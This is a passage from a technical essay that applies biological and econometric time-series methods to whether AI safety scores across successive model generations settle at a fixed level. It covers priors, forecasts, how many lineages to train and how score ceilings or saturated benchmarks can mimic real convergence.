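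Suppose a company trained an unlimited number of parallel lineages from one ancestor, drawn at random from the long-run distribution, and scored only the models eight generations later. With q = 0.1 and a known, the standard error of θ could not fall below about 0.1 if a were 0.9, or below 0.65 if a were 0.99.

If the biologist treats the ancestor's trait as a fixed unknown, the problem becomes an exact ridge. The expected trait today is a weighted average:

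θ(1 − aⁿ) + x(0)aⁿ

A single average can't determine both θ and x(0). With a = 0.9 and n = 8, an average of 0.43 fits an ancestor at 1 with an optimum at 0, but also an ancestor at 0 with an optimum at 0.75. An AI evaluator can avoid this by scoring the ancestor, and should therefore keep the ancestor's weights. Observations at different times also help in biology. Ho and Ané show that the optimum can be estimated consistently if all the species branched directly from the ancestor, and half were observed after one length of time and half after another.

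Biological software often deals with the ridge by convention. *Analysis of Evolutionary Rates in an OU Framework* (Beaulieu and O'Meara, 2026), the manual for the package OUwie, describes a check that warns users when neither the ancestral state nor the optima are identifiable. By default, the package drops the separate ancestral state and gives its weight to the optimum that applied at the root of the tree. A simulation on the phytools blog (2026) likewise sets the two equal, because it was unclear whether the data could separate them.

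This convention may be reasonable for an ancestor that lived long ago under the same conditions as its descendants, but it could be badly wrong for a lineage of AI models. Setting θ equal to the first observed score would put the far-start lineage's fixed point at 1, and the statistical model would then have to treat the lineage's whole decline as chance.

### How priors shape the estimate

A Bayesian analysis always produces a finite answer if its priors are proper, meaning that each has a total probability of one. But when the likelihood is nearly flat, that answer depends mostly on the priors. Cornuault (2022) examined this effect in *Bayesian Analyses of Comparative Data with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Model* and found that the prior for the strength of the pull affects the estimate of every other parameter.

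Cornuault measured the pull by how much it had reduced the trait's variance since the common ancestor, compared with a random walk. In the running example, the variance after eight generations is 0.043 for the contracting lineage and 0.08 for a random walk, a reduction of 46 percent. Two published studies had used the same prior for the strength of the pull, but on trees of very different heights. In one, the prior put 95 percent of its weight on reductions below 12 percent, which is practically the same as assuming a random walk. In the other, it put 95 percent on reductions above 98 percent, which means assuming that almost no trace of ancestry remained.

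Cornuault then simulated 180 data sets with 10 to 40 species and analysed each under both priors. For traits that had followed a random walk, the posterior under the random-walk prior matched the prior. The opposite prior gave a different posterior, though the data shifted it toward a random walk. When the true pull was strong, the posterior under the random-walk prior often had two peaks, one near the true value and one where the prior was concentrated. In trees with 300 species and a strong pull, the data outweighed the priors and both analyses recovered the true value.

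The effect on the optimum is especially misleading. The estimated distribution of the optimum was about as wide as its prior when the analysis put the pull near zero, but narrow and centred on the average of the observed traits when it put the pull high. A reader would naturally attribute that narrowness to the data, although it could come entirely from the prior on the pull. For an alignment series, a prior that favours fast contraction would place θ close to the recent scores and make the current level look permanent.

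A vague prior can still strongly affect the result, because a prior that is flat on one scale is sharply peaked on another. Suppose one evaluator of the near-start lineage considers every a between 0 and 1 equally likely, and another considers every half-life between 0 and 100 generations equally likely. Before seeing any data, the first gives a 10 percent probability to contraction slower than in the running example (a above 0.9), and the second gives it 93 percent. If both also use a flat prior on the intercept and the eight transitions give an estimate of exactly a = 0.9, these probabilities become roughly 19 and 94 percent.

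A flat prior on θ is not neutral either, because it favors values of a close to 1. For each value of a, the range of θ values that fit the scores has a width proportional to 1/(1 − a), so more fixed points are compatible with a value of a near 1. With a completely flat prior, this advantage grows without limit as a approaches 1.

Cornuault recommends that researchers without firm prior knowledge work with quantities the data can identify: the expected trait today, its variance and the proportional reduction in variance described above. They can give that reduction a flat prior between 0 and 1, which worked well on the simulated data, including random walks and strong pulls. Cornuault acknowledges the objection that the reduction depends on how long the process has run. An evaluator who applied this prior after eight generations and again after sixteen would be making different assumptions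 about the same lineage. This is a drawback for a developer who wants to predict future generations, and a prior stated directly on the half-life is easier to defend if there is any evidence to base it on.

### Forecasts beyond the observed generations

A forecast starts from the present score x(n), where the expected change in the next generation is δ = (1 − a)(θ − x(n)). Adding up the expected changes over the next h generations gives

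δ × (1 − aʰ)/(1 − a)

The second factor acts as an effective number of generations. If a = 1, it equals h. If a = 0.9, it is 2.7 for three generations, 6.5 for ten and 9.9 for fifty. Short-range forecasts therefore depend mainly on δ and hardly on a, while long-range forecasts depend mainly on a.

The table gives forecasts for the far-start lineage after a ninth score of 0.43. The contracting model uses the true a and θ. One random walk has no drift, and the other continues the observed average fall of 0.071 per generation. Each ± is one standard deviation, which in the last column includes the uncertainty in the estimated drift.

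| Generations ahead | Contraction, a = 0.9 | Random walk, no drift | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.10 | 0.36 ± 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.31 ± 0.16 | 0.43 ± 0.17 | 0.22 ± 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.15 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.32 | −0.28 ± 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.00 ± 0.23 | 0.43 ± 0.71 | −3.13 ± 1.90 |

For the next three generations, the forecasts of the contracting model and the random walk with drift differ by no more than about their own noise. After fifty generations, the contracting model predicts a failure rate between 0.6 and 1.6 percent, taking two standard deviations on each side, while the random walk with drift gives a range from 0.5 to 91 percent.

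Most of the width of that last range comes from uncertainty in the drift estimate. With eight transitions, the average drift has a standard error of 0.035 per generation, which grows to 1.77 over fifty generations, compared with 0.71 for the accumulated training noise. The contracting model's range is narrow because the evaluator treats a and θ as known. If the evaluator allowed for their uncertainty, the range would include paths toward −1.66 and lower.

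Forecasting from only the best-fitting model would conceal all this. Beaulieu and O'Meara's manual quotes a warning from the biologist Thomas Hansen that reconstructed ancestors reflect the process the researcher assumed. Someone who assumes no trend will find none. Forecasts also reflect the assumed process, but they can eventually be checked against later generations.

### Reporting what the scores determine

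The expected change at the present score is worth reporting because it stays finite and meaningful for every value of a. It is −0.04 per generation for the far-start lineage, with a standard error of 0.06, and −0.01 for the near-start lineage, with a standard error of 0.04. At two standard errors below the far-start estimate, the score would fall by about 0.17, raising the odds of failure by 18 percent in one generation. A developer can use that figure to decide whether to train the next model, and can revise it once that model has been scored.

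A profile likelihood shows how well the scores determine one parameter when the others are free to adjust. For each value of θ, the evaluator finds the a and q that fit best and records the likelihood. In a regular problem the curve has a single peak, and the values of θ whose log likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95 percent interval. For the far start, with q known, the curve is nearly flat except for one substantial dip near 0.77, in the range that Fieller's set excludes. The log likelihood ends only 0.16 below its maximum as θ goes to plus or minus infinity, so infinitely distant fixed points keep 85 percent of the maximum likelihood. A standard error summarises only the curvature at the peak, so it doesn't show the dip or the flatness elsewhere.

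The profile for a converts into limits on the half-life, which Grabowski and colleagues, in their dispute with Cooper and colleagues, wanted biologists to report. With θ unknown, values of a within two standard errors of 0.9 run from about 0.54 to well above 1, so the half-life is at least 1.1 generations and has no upper limit. With θ known, it would lie between about 3 and somewhat more than 100 generations. Even a lower limit is useful for safety, because it shows how quickly a harmful deviation could disappear without intervention. When a is close to 1, the evaluator should set the threshold for these intervals by simulation, as with the tests for a random walk.

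An evaluator making a long-run claim can show how it varies with the assumed contraction rate a. Fixing a at 0.6 for the far-start lineage gives a fixed point of 0.53 with a standard error of only 0.09, which would put the true θ six standard errors away. Fixing a at 0.99 gives a fixed point of −6.4 with a standard error of 3.5, which corresponds to a long-run failure rate of 86 percent. Both values of a lie within two standard errors of its estimate. Publishing a single long-run failure rate from eight transitions therefore means choosing a value between these extremes, and the evaluator should state the prior or assumption behind that choice.

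## How many generations and how many lineages

Eight transitions from a single lineage are rarely enough to rule out a random walk, and the interval estimate they give for the fixed point usually has no finite limits. Running several lineages under the same succession map provides more information without requiring more generations. The amount depends mainly on where the lineages start and what they have in common.

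### Lineages needed when the fixed point is known

Suppose an evaluator knows θ and sees the true scores. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level looks only for contraction, and rejects a random walk if the estimated contraction rate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For 80 percent power, the true rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, which makes 2.49 in all. Averaging over m independent lineages divides the standard error by √m, so the number needed is

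m = (2.49 × s/(1 − a))²

where s is the standard error of a from one lineage. For the lineage that starts at distance 1, s is 0.047 and m comes to 1.4, so two lineages are enough. For the one that starts at distance 0.2, s is 0.165 and the evaluator needs 17.

The table applies this formula to other cases. It assumes that θ is known, q = 0.1, evaluation is perfect, and the lineages are independent and have the same a. The numbers are large-sample approximations, rounded up. The smallest are the least reliable.

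| a | Starting distance | 4 transitions | 8 transitions | 16 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 36 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 128 | 54 | 23 |

Only the ratio of distance to generation noise matters, so a start at distance 1 with q = 0.5 needs as many lineages as a start at 0.2 with q = 0.1.

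From the near start with a = 0.9, the total number of transitions needed hardly depends on how the evaluator divides them into lineages. It is 144 with 36 lineages of four transitions and 128 with eight lineages of sixteen. From the far start, short lineages need fewer transitions in total. Before rounding, the formula gives about 8 transitions with lineages of four and 17 with lineages of sixteen, because the later transitions take place close to θ, where they provide little information.

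### Starting on both sides of the fixed point

When θ is unknown but the same for every lineage, where the lineages start matters far more than how many there are. Two lineages that both start at +1 give a standard error of about 0.12 for a. Starting one at +1 and the other at −1 reduces it to about 0.034, practically the same as for two far-start lineages with θ known. In the running example, this opposite pair has a power of about 90 percent, while reaching 80 percent with every start at +1 would take 15 lineages.

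The reason is easiest to see in the gap between the two lineages. Subtracting one lineage's equation from the other's gives

g(t+1) = a·g(t) + w₁(t+1) − w₂(t+1)

where g is the gap. The fixed point has dropped out, so the evaluator doesn't need to know it. For the opposite pair, the gap starts at 2 and shrinks to about 0.86 over eight generations, while the noise in it is only 0.14 per generation. Two lineages with the same start have no gap except the one that noise creates. They follow nearly the same path downward, and the evaluator has to infer a from how quickly that path levels off.

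Starting two lineages from opposite points also makes it possible to distinguish contraction from drift, which can't be done with a single lineage in eight generations. Drift moves both lineages in the same direction and doesn't change the gap between them, while contraction narrows it.

The fixed point becomes easier to locate because the scores now lie on both sides of it. The standard error of θ is about 0.25 for the opposite pair and 0.86 for two lineages at +1. For the opposite pair, two standard errors on each side of the true value cover long-run failure rates from 0.6 to 1.6 percent, which is narrow enough to be useful.

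The starting values don't have to be symmetrical. The two lineages in the example, which start at 1 and 0.2, give a standard error of 0.074 if they share a fixed point, about half the 0.16 that the evaluator would get by estimating a separate fixed point for each.

If the evaluator corrects for attenuation, an evaluation error of 0.1 raises the opposite pair's standard error from 0.034 to about 0.039 and lowers its power to about 80 percent. A bigger practical difficulty is that a developer would have to deliberately produce the lower start, which has a failure rate of about 2.7 percent, and the succession map may not be a straight line that far from the usual scores.

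### Lineages with separate fixed points

Lineages that differ in architecture or training data may settle at different levels. If the evaluator ignores this, the regression counts lasting differences between lineages as retained deviations, and contraction looks too slow. Suppose many settled lineages have a = 0.9 and their fixed points vary with a standard deviation of 0.23, the same as the long-run spread within each lineage. The pooled slope is then 0.95, so contraction appears to happen at half its true rate. The opposite pair is less sensitive to these differences. If its fixed points are +0.2 and −0.2, the gap approaches 0.4 instead of zero, and the estimate of a is about 0.925.

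Economists call data on many units over several periods a panel, and they usually handle such differences by giving each unit its own intercept, or fixed effect. This amounts to measuring each lineage's scores from that lineage's own average, which brings back the short-series bias within every lineage. *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects* (Nickell, 1981) derives formulas for this bias and shows that it remains as the number of units goes to infinity if the number of periods stays fixed. Adding lineages therefore makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

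With an unlimited number of independent lineages, the error in a is

−q²K/S, where K = [n − (1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a)] / [n(1 − a)]

Here S is the expected sum of squared distances of a lineage's scores from its own average. For a = 0.9 and n = 8, K is 2.88. The error depends on the starts because S does. The table gives the value the estimate converges to with eight transitions and perfect evaluation.

| Lineages | Estimate of a |
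|---|---|
| a = 0.9, start 1 from own fixed point | 0.81 |
| a = 0.9, start 0.2 from own fixed point | 0.59 |
| a = 0.9, settled | 0.60 |
| Random walk | 0.67 |

A thousand random walks would therefore appear to lose a third of each deviation per generation. Contracting lineages that start far from their own fixed points give a higher estimate than random walks, because a steady decline keeps successive scores close together.

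Phillips and Sul (2007), in *Bias in dynamic panel estimation with fixed effects*, recommend correcting this error the way indirect inference does for a single series. In a simulation with a = 0.9, an outside explanatory variable and 500 series of ten periods, the correction cut the mean squared error of a by 98 percent. The method works better here than in a single series because there is little noise for the correction to magnify.

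But their formula for contracting series assumes that the series have already settled around their fixed point when they start. If an evaluator applied it to the lineages that start far from the fixed point, the uncorrected estimate would be 0.81. Because this is above the 0.67 expected from a random walk, the correction would return a = 1, meaning no contraction. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by simulating lineages with the same starting scores as the real ones.

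Allowing each lineage its own time trend as well more than doubles the bias. For random walks with eight transitions, the estimate converges to 0.25. Phillips and Sul simulated 1,000 series of three periods with a = 0.9 and, after removing the trends, obtained an estimate of −0.53.

Another group of remedies, which *Estimating dynamic panel models* traces to Anderson and Hsiao and to Arellano and Bond, removes the intercepts by looking at changes:

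x(t+1) − x(t) = a[x(t) − x(t−1)] + w(t+1) − w(t)

Ordinary regression fails here because w(t) is part of both the predictor and the error. The evaluator instead uses an older score, x(t−1), as an instrument, a variable that helps predict x(t) − x(t−1) but is unrelated to the later noise. With evaluation error, the instrument must be one generation older. The older score predicts the change only because of the pull toward the fixed point, so it predicts almost nothing when a is close to 1. Phillips and Sul warn that the estimates can then be highly variable, so this method is a poor choice for slow contraction.

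If the fixed effect is known, the bias becomes negligible as the number of series grows. Lineages with one shared θ have nearly the same advantage, because data from all of them can be used to estimate it. A developer who trains lineages for this purpose should therefore use the same recipe for all of them and vary only the starting point.

### Panel tests for a random walk

Panel unit-root tests extend the Dickey–Fuller approach to many series at once. Stata's *xtunitroot* manual compares six kinds. Five have the null hypothesis that every series has a = 1, while the Hadri test has the null hypothesis that none does. Some tests, such as Levin–Lin–Chu, assume that all contracting series share one a, and others, such as Im–Pesaran–Shin, let each have its own.

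Many of these tests are designed for long series and would suit nine scores poorly. The Levin–Lin–Chu test with fixed effects requires the number of periods to grow faster than the number of series. Harris and Tzavalis (1999), in *Inference for unit roots in dynamic panels*, derived tests for a fixed number of periods and found that their statistics, unlike the Dickey–Fuller statistic, become normally distributed as the number of series grows. But according to Stata's documentation, with fixed effects and fewer than 10 or 15 periods, the actual false-alarm rate can be far from the nominal one. A small adjustment largely corrects this but greatly reduces the test's power.

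Power is already low when lineages have separate fixed points. By a large-sample calculation, the Harris–Tzavalis test needs roughly 150 settled lineages to reach 80 percent power with a = 0.9 and eight transitions. If every lineage starts a distance of 1 from its own fixed point, adding lineages reduces power. The test rejects a random walk when the estimate is well below 0.67, but these lineages give estimates around 0.81, so with a large enough panel the test would almost never reject.

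Rejecting the null hypothesis that every lineage follows a random walk implies only that at least one does not. Pesaran (2012), in *On the interpretation of panel unit root tests*, argues that researchers should take a rejection as evidence that a statistically significant proportion of the series are stationary. When the series are fairly long, he recommends also reporting the proportion for which individual tests reject. With eight transitions, individual tests have so little power that this proportion would mostly reflect chance. Kapetanios points out that a rejection doesn't show which series caused it. A company that ran ten lineages and rejected the null hypothesis would therefore have no assurance about the lineage it meant to continue.

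Assuming that all lineages share the same value of a avoids this ambiguity, but the assumption may be wrong. In Stata's example, economists test whether countries' growth rates converge, and a single rate of convergence for all countries is too restrictive. The assumption is more plausible for AI lineages if one developer trains them all with the same recipe.

### Shocks that lineages share

All the calculations so far treat lineages as independent. Lineages at one company often use the same new dataset or the same software, and a flaw in either would move all of them together. Let ρ be the correlation between two lineages' random steps in the same generation. If θ is known and every lineage starts the same distance above it, m lineages are worth only about

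m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number is worth just two.

When two lineages have opposite starts, shared shocks make the estimate of a more precise. A shock that moves both lineages by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged, so it doesn't affect the estimate. With ρ = 0.5, the opposite pair's standard error for a falls from 0.034 to 0.024. Shared shocks still make the estimate of θ less precise, because a run of downward shocks looks the same as a lower fixed point. Over eight transitions, shared shocks of this size keep the standard error of θ above about 0.25, no matter how many lineages there are.

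Phillips and Sul proved more generally that when a few shared shocks affect every series, the pooled estimate of a converges, as the number of series grows, to a random value that depends on the shocks that occurred. A second panel of a thousand lineages, run in another year, could give a clearly different estimate with an equally small reported standard error. The randomness fades if there are many independent shocks.

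Subtracting each generation's average across lineages removes shocks that affect all lineages equally. It also helps when the effects differ. Phillips and Sul simulated 100 series of 25 periods with a = 0.9 and one shared shock per period, whose effect varied up to fourfold across series. Subtracting the averages cut the mean squared error of a by about 60 percent. Also correcting the bias and weighting the series by their estimated error correlations raised the reduction to about 99 percent. They had already reported in *Dynamic panel estimation and homogeneity testing under cross section dependence* that estimating these correlations improves precision. *Unit Root Inference in Generally Trending and Cross-Correlated Fixed-T Panels* presents a random-walk test that allows for several shared shocks and needs few periods but many series.

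If the lineages all start at the same point, subtracting the average also removes the decline they have in common, which makes the estimate of a less precise. For two lineages that both start at +1, the standard error of a rises from 0.12 to 0.23.

If one judge scores every lineage and is equally lenient toward all of them, its errors cancel in the gap between lineages, just as shared shocks do, even if its standards drift from generation to generation. We can't distinguish a drifting judge from real change using a single lineage's scores, but we can still detect contraction using an opposite pair. The level of θ remains uncertain by the size of the judge's bias.

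Lineages that learn from one another are a more serious problem. Suppose two lineages whose scores would otherwise follow random walks are trained partly on each other's outputs, so that each new score is 95 percent its own predecessor's and 5 percent the other lineage's, plus noise. The gap between them shrinks by 10 percent per generation on average, as in the running example, although nothing pulls either lineage toward a fixed point and their average still follows a random walk. Developers who want to estimate a from the gap therefore have to keep each lineage's outputs out of the other's training data.

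### Branching from one ancestor

The easiest way to get many lineages is to copy one model and train the copies separately. The copies then share part of the ancestor's deviation from θ, and this shared part sets the limit that Ho and Ané proved for living species.

Ané, Ho and Roch (2014), in *Phase transition on the convergence rate of parameter estimation*, calculated how much the extra branches are worth. If m branches leave the ancestor at once, run separately for n generations and are scored only at the end, the variance of the estimated θ is

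V × [a²ⁿ + (1 − a²ⁿ)/m]

where V is the long-run variance. This assumes that a is known and that the ancestor is a random draw from the long-run distribution. In the running example, one branch gives a standard error of 0.23, five give 0.14 and twenty give 0.11, already close to the limit of 0.10. All the branches together are worth no more than 1/a²ⁿ independent lineages, about 5.4 here.

Later branching helps even less. Ho and Ané derived a lower limit on the error in θ that depends on how many branches leave the ancestor and how long they run before splitting again. If two branches leave the ancestor and split again after four generations, the standard error of θ stays above about 0.13, however many new branches form.

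Ané and colleagues also found a threshold for trees that keep branching. In the notation used here, extra models add little information about θ once their number grows by a factor of more than 1/a² per generation. For a = 0.9, the threshold is 23 percent growth, so a company that doubled its models every generation would be far above it.

They applied the rule to a published study of body size in 3,185 mammal species to see whether measuring the other 1,322 species in the family tree would be worthwhile. They advised against it, at least for estimating the optimum, because the pull toward the optimum was so weak compared with the rate of branching.

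Extra branches still help estimate the strength of the pull. Two sister branches share an ancestor and a fixed point, so both cancel in the difference between the branches. After k generations apart, that difference has a variance of 2V(1 − a²ᵏ), which levels off if the branches contract and keeps growing if they follow random walks. With a = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the variance is 0.036 after two generations and 0.086 after eight, compared with 0.04 and 0.16 for random walks. One separation time isn't enough, because a smaller q could also explain a smaller variance. The estimator that Ané and colleagues propose therefore needs many splits at each of two different ages.

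The limit on θ doesn't apply if an evaluator also scores the ancestor and the models in between. But branches from one unaltered ancestor all start at the same score, so they lack the spread of starting scores that makes a pair so informative. A developer who has to start from one model could restore that spread by altering some copies to score higher and others to score lower before training begins.

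### Repeated evaluations or more generations

Ecologists have a similar choice between counting a population more often and counting it for longer. See and Holmes (2015), in *Reducing bias and improving precision in species extinction forecasts*, simulated declining populations over periods of 5 to 60 years, with 15 to 90 counts in total. Their model is a random walk with drift and measurement error, so it has no contraction rate. They ran 500 simulations for each combination and compared the scatter of the estimates.

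The precision of the trend estimate depended on the length of the period and hardly at all on the number of counts. The precision of the measurement error estimate depended mainly on the number of counts, and the precision of the estimate of real random change depended on both. *Comparison of Estimation Methods*, an appendix to the study, reports that maximum likelihood was less biased and more precise than two methods based on differences between counts, especially for the trend.

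See and Holmes focused mainly on the risk that a population would fall below a critical level. When the variance of real change was five times that of measurement error, counting twice a year for 30 years made the estimated risk of a 50 percent decline about 20 percent more precise than counting once a year. A third annual count added very little. Two counts a year for 20 years were as good as one a year for 30 years, so managers could act a decade earlier by making ten more counts in total. Repeat counts did little for the risk estimate when measurement error had the larger variance. Surprisingly, they helped most when counts were already fairly accurate, because the risk then depended heavily on the size of the real fluctuations, which the repeats helped to separate from measurement error.

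Their risk estimates became much less precise with fewer than 20 years of data, regardless of the number of counts. The exact threshold depends on the noise, but the trend result applies directly to AI lineages. If a lineage follows a random walk, re-evaluating it more will not improve an estimate of its drift much beyond what the generation noise allows.

When the relative size of the two noises is unknown, See and Holmes recommend making several counts in each of the first few years and then deciding how many to continue with.

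### Dividing 36 training runs

Suppose a developer can do 36 training runs on small research models and wants to estimate a and θ. Each generation takes one run, and so does each starting model. Half of the lineages start at +1 and half at −1. All share one θ, and a = 0.9 and q = 0.1 as before. The table gives approximate standard errors, which assume perfect evaluation except in the third column.

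| Lineages × transitions | Error of a | Error of a with r = 0.1 | Error of θ | Error of a if all start at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 × 1 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.24 | no estimate |
| 12 × 2 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 6 × 5 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 4 × 8 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 2 × 17 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

With opposite starts, the split between lineages and generations makes surprisingly little difference. Evaluation error puts the shortest lineages at a disadvantage, because each score is then used in only one or two transitions, and the best designs have about five to eight. If all the lineages had to start at +1, a few long ones would work better. A single lineage of 35 transitions would give a standard error of 0.053, still about twice that of four lineages with opposite starts, and would take more than four times as long.

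The choice between six lineages of five transitions and four of eight depends on how much the developer trusts the assumption that the lineages share one θ. If that assumption fails and the evaluator has to fit separate fixed points, the bias in a is about −0.17 with five transitions and −0.09 with eight, so four lineages of eight are the safer choice. They also include more generations close to θ, where a lineage in real use would eventually stay.

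The remaining decision is how many times to evaluate each of the 36 models. With r = 0.1, evaluating every model a second time improves the estimate of a as much as adding 16 percent more lineages, which would require about six more training runs. The second evaluation is therefore worthwhile if one evaluation costs less than about a sixth as much as a training run. Going from two evaluations to five is worthwhile only if each costs less than about a thirtieth as much as a training run. The developer doesn't know r and q in advance, but can follow the ecologists' advice by evaluating the four starting models and their first two or three successors five times each, then setting the number of repeats for the rest.

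## Score limits and release thresholds that imitate contraction

A model cannot behave well in more than 100 percent of test scenarios, and developers are unlikely to release one that behaves well in too few. Either limit can keep a series of scores within a narrow range even if nothing pulls the underlying trait toward a fixed point. Corrections for ordinary evaluation error do not remove this effect, because they assume the error can move a score any distance in either direction.

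### Why a wandering pass rate drifts toward 50 percent

Evaluators usually publish the pass rate s, the share of scenarios in which the model behaves as intended, rather than the log-odds score x:

s = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal steps in the trait x produce unequal steps in the score s. From a pass rate of 50 percent, a step of 0.5 in log-odds changes the rate by 12 points in either direction. From 97 percent, an upward step of the same size raises the rate by 1.2 points and a downward step lowers it by 1.9. If both steps are equally likely, the pass rate falls by about 0.35 points on average, although the trait has no tendency to fall.

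For a small random step w, the new pass rate is approximately

s + s(1 − s)w + ½s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)w²

In a random walk without drift, w averages zero and w² averages q², so the expected change in the pass rate is

½q²s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)

This equals −q²s(1 − s)(s − ½), which is positive below 50 percent and negative above it. It therefore looks like contraction toward 50 percent at a rate of q²s(1 − s), which is at most q²/4. With q = 0.1, that rate is at most 0.25 percent per generation, and only 0.03 percent at a pass rate of 97 percent, where an evaluator would need well over 2,000 generations to detect it. The effect matters only if the random steps between generations are large, around 1 in log-odds.

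Although the pass rate drifts toward 50 percent on average, it doesn't settle there. Random steps in s shrink in proportion to s(1 − s), so a lineage near either limit moves very little and can stay there for a long time. Across many random walks that start at 97 percent with q = 0.5, the average pass rate after 100 generations is about 74 percent, but the median is still 97 percent. Some lineages have fallen a long way, while others have moved so close to 100 percent that further gains hardly show. Given enough time, nearly all of them end up close to 0 or 100 percent, whereas real contraction would gather them around 50 percent.

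### Steady change that looks like convergence

A steady trend imitates contraction much more strongly. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 97.27 percent of requests that broke the company's rules, and its successor, Opus 4.1, to 98.76 percent. The gain is 1.49 percentage points, or 0.80 in log-odds.

If two more successors each gained another 0.80 in log-odds, their rates would be 99.44 and 99.75 percent. The gains in percentage points would shrink from 1.49 to 0.68 and then 0.31. Fitting the linear model to the percentages would give a retention factor a of about 0.45 and a fixed point at 100 percent. In log-odds, the same series has a = 1 and rises by a constant 0.80 per generation.

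Percentages also distort real contraction. In the running example, the true contraction rate is 10 percent and the fixed point is a failure rate of 1 percent. In the first generation, the distance to the fixed point in percentage points shrinks by only 6 percent from a start 1 above it in log-odds, but by 15 percent from a start 1 below it.

The order of the system card's margins of error also reverses in log-odds. Anthropic gives ±0.43 points for Opus 4 and ±0.29 for Opus 4.1, so the newer model's rate seems more precise. In log-odds the margins are about 0.16 and 0.24, because the newer model failed less often and precision on this scale depends mostly on the number of failures.

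### Clipping, saturation and coarse scales

Switching to log-odds doesn't help if the evaluation has already discarded the differences between models. The table shows three ways this can happen to a long, settled lineage with the example's true values, a = 0.9, θ = 0 and q = 0.1. The estimates are large-sample approximations for an evaluator who regresses each recorded score on the previous one and ignores the distortion.

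| Recorded score | Estimate of a | Estimate of θ | Estimate of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Clipped at θ | 0.87 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Clipped 0.23 below θ | 0.81 | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| Log-odds from 1,000 scenarios | 0.31 | about 0 | 0.37 |
| Rounded to steps of 0.5 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.18 |

Under hard clipping, the evaluator records every score above a ceiling as the ceiling itself. A lineage at the ceiling can then only appear to stay level or fall. If a random walk's true score is exactly at the ceiling, its recorded score falls by 0.4q on average in the next generation. Clipping also hides all movement above the ceiling, so the estimate of q is too small. The estimated fixed point lies below the ceiling regardless of where the real one is.

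A saturated test has too few failures left to distinguish good models from better ones. In log-odds, the sampling error from N scenarios is about 1/√(Ns(1 − s)), where s is the pass rate, so it grows as s approaches 100 percent. With 1,000 scenarios and a failure rate of 1 percent, the error is 0.32, more than three times the generation noise. Most of the recorded movement is then chance, so q appears too large and contraction much too fast. The average score is still a reasonable but imprecise estimate of θ. Even with 10,000 scenarios, the error rises from 0.1 at a failure rate of 1 percent to 0.16 at the far start's 0.37 percent.

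Scores can also start to saturate well below 100 percent. Suppose a faulty grader marks 1 percent of scenarios as failures whatever the model does. The apparent fixed point is then a failure rate of 2 percent instead of 1, and real movements near it look half as large, so the estimate of q falls to about 0.05. Contraction from the far start also looks slower, at about 7 percent in the first generation.

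*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The survey notes that saturation depends on which models the evaluator compares and how precisely, so it doesn't begin at any single score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that scores near the ceiling often fail to separate models in ways that matter in use, and questioned the common assumption that keeping test items private protects against saturation.

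The problem also affects safety tests of current models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on a test of whether models can evade screening of synthetic DNA orders. All the models compared reached the maximum on two of the five grading criteria, so those two could no longer distinguish them.

A coarse judge scale causes a different error, because it hides small real changes within a step and records a small change across a boundary as a full step. If each step covers 0.5 in log-odds and θ lies in the middle of a step, the settled lineage in the example receives the same score in 72 percent of generations. Over a long series, this rounding makes q look too large and contraction look too fast. Over nine generations, the scores may all be identical, which gives a q of zero and no estimate of a.

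*Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 10.0 out of 10 for safety and honesty in coding tasks. A successor's scores can only stay the same or fall, even if the underlying trait follows a random walk.

### Testing for a random walk within limits

In *Limited time series with a unit root* (2003, journal version 2005), Cavaliere worked out how limits affect the standard tests. He studied random walks that move freely until a step would cross a limit, and are then kept inside it. Examples include unemployment rates, which can't fall below zero, and exchange rates that governments keep within an agreed band.

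The size of the distortion depends on the distance from the first value to the limit, divided by q√n, the distance a random walk typically covers in n steps. If that ratio is large, the series rarely reaches the limit and the usual tests work. If it is small, the limit repeatedly turns the series back, and the tests falsely indicate a pull toward a fixed point.

With limits on both sides at a ratio of 0.9, the correct long-series threshold for the Dickey–Fuller t statistic moves from −2.86 to −3.17, and at 0.3 it is −3.97. With only a lower limit, at the ratio of about 0.325 that Cavaliere estimated for the unemployment rate of American men, the standard test still rejects a true random walk about 14 percent of the time.

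His analysis of European exchange rates from 1987 to 1993 shows how much the correction can affect the result. Governments held each currency within 2.25 percent of an agreed rate against the German mark. The test statistics for the French franc and the Dutch guilder were almost identical, at −3.243 and −3.242, and both rejected a random walk under the standard threshold. The franc had moved widely within its band, and its corrected threshold was −3.59, so the band alone could explain its apparent return. The evidence of a real pull remained for the guilder, which had moved little within its band and had a corrected threshold of −2.87.

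In *Testing for unit roots in bounded time series*, Cavaliere and Xu (2014) developed tests that performed better than Cavaliere's original ones. To use them, the evaluator estimates how far away the limits are relative to the typical random movement, simulates random walks with the same limits, and takes the threshold from the simulations. Alkhalaf's free software *boundedur* (2026) implements this procedure. In *GLS based unit root tests for bounded processes*, Carrion-i-Silvestre and Gadea (2013) adapted the more powerful test of Elliott and colleagues to series with limits. Power improved in their simulations of 500 observations, but with the tightest limits the corrected tests still rejected true random walks too often.

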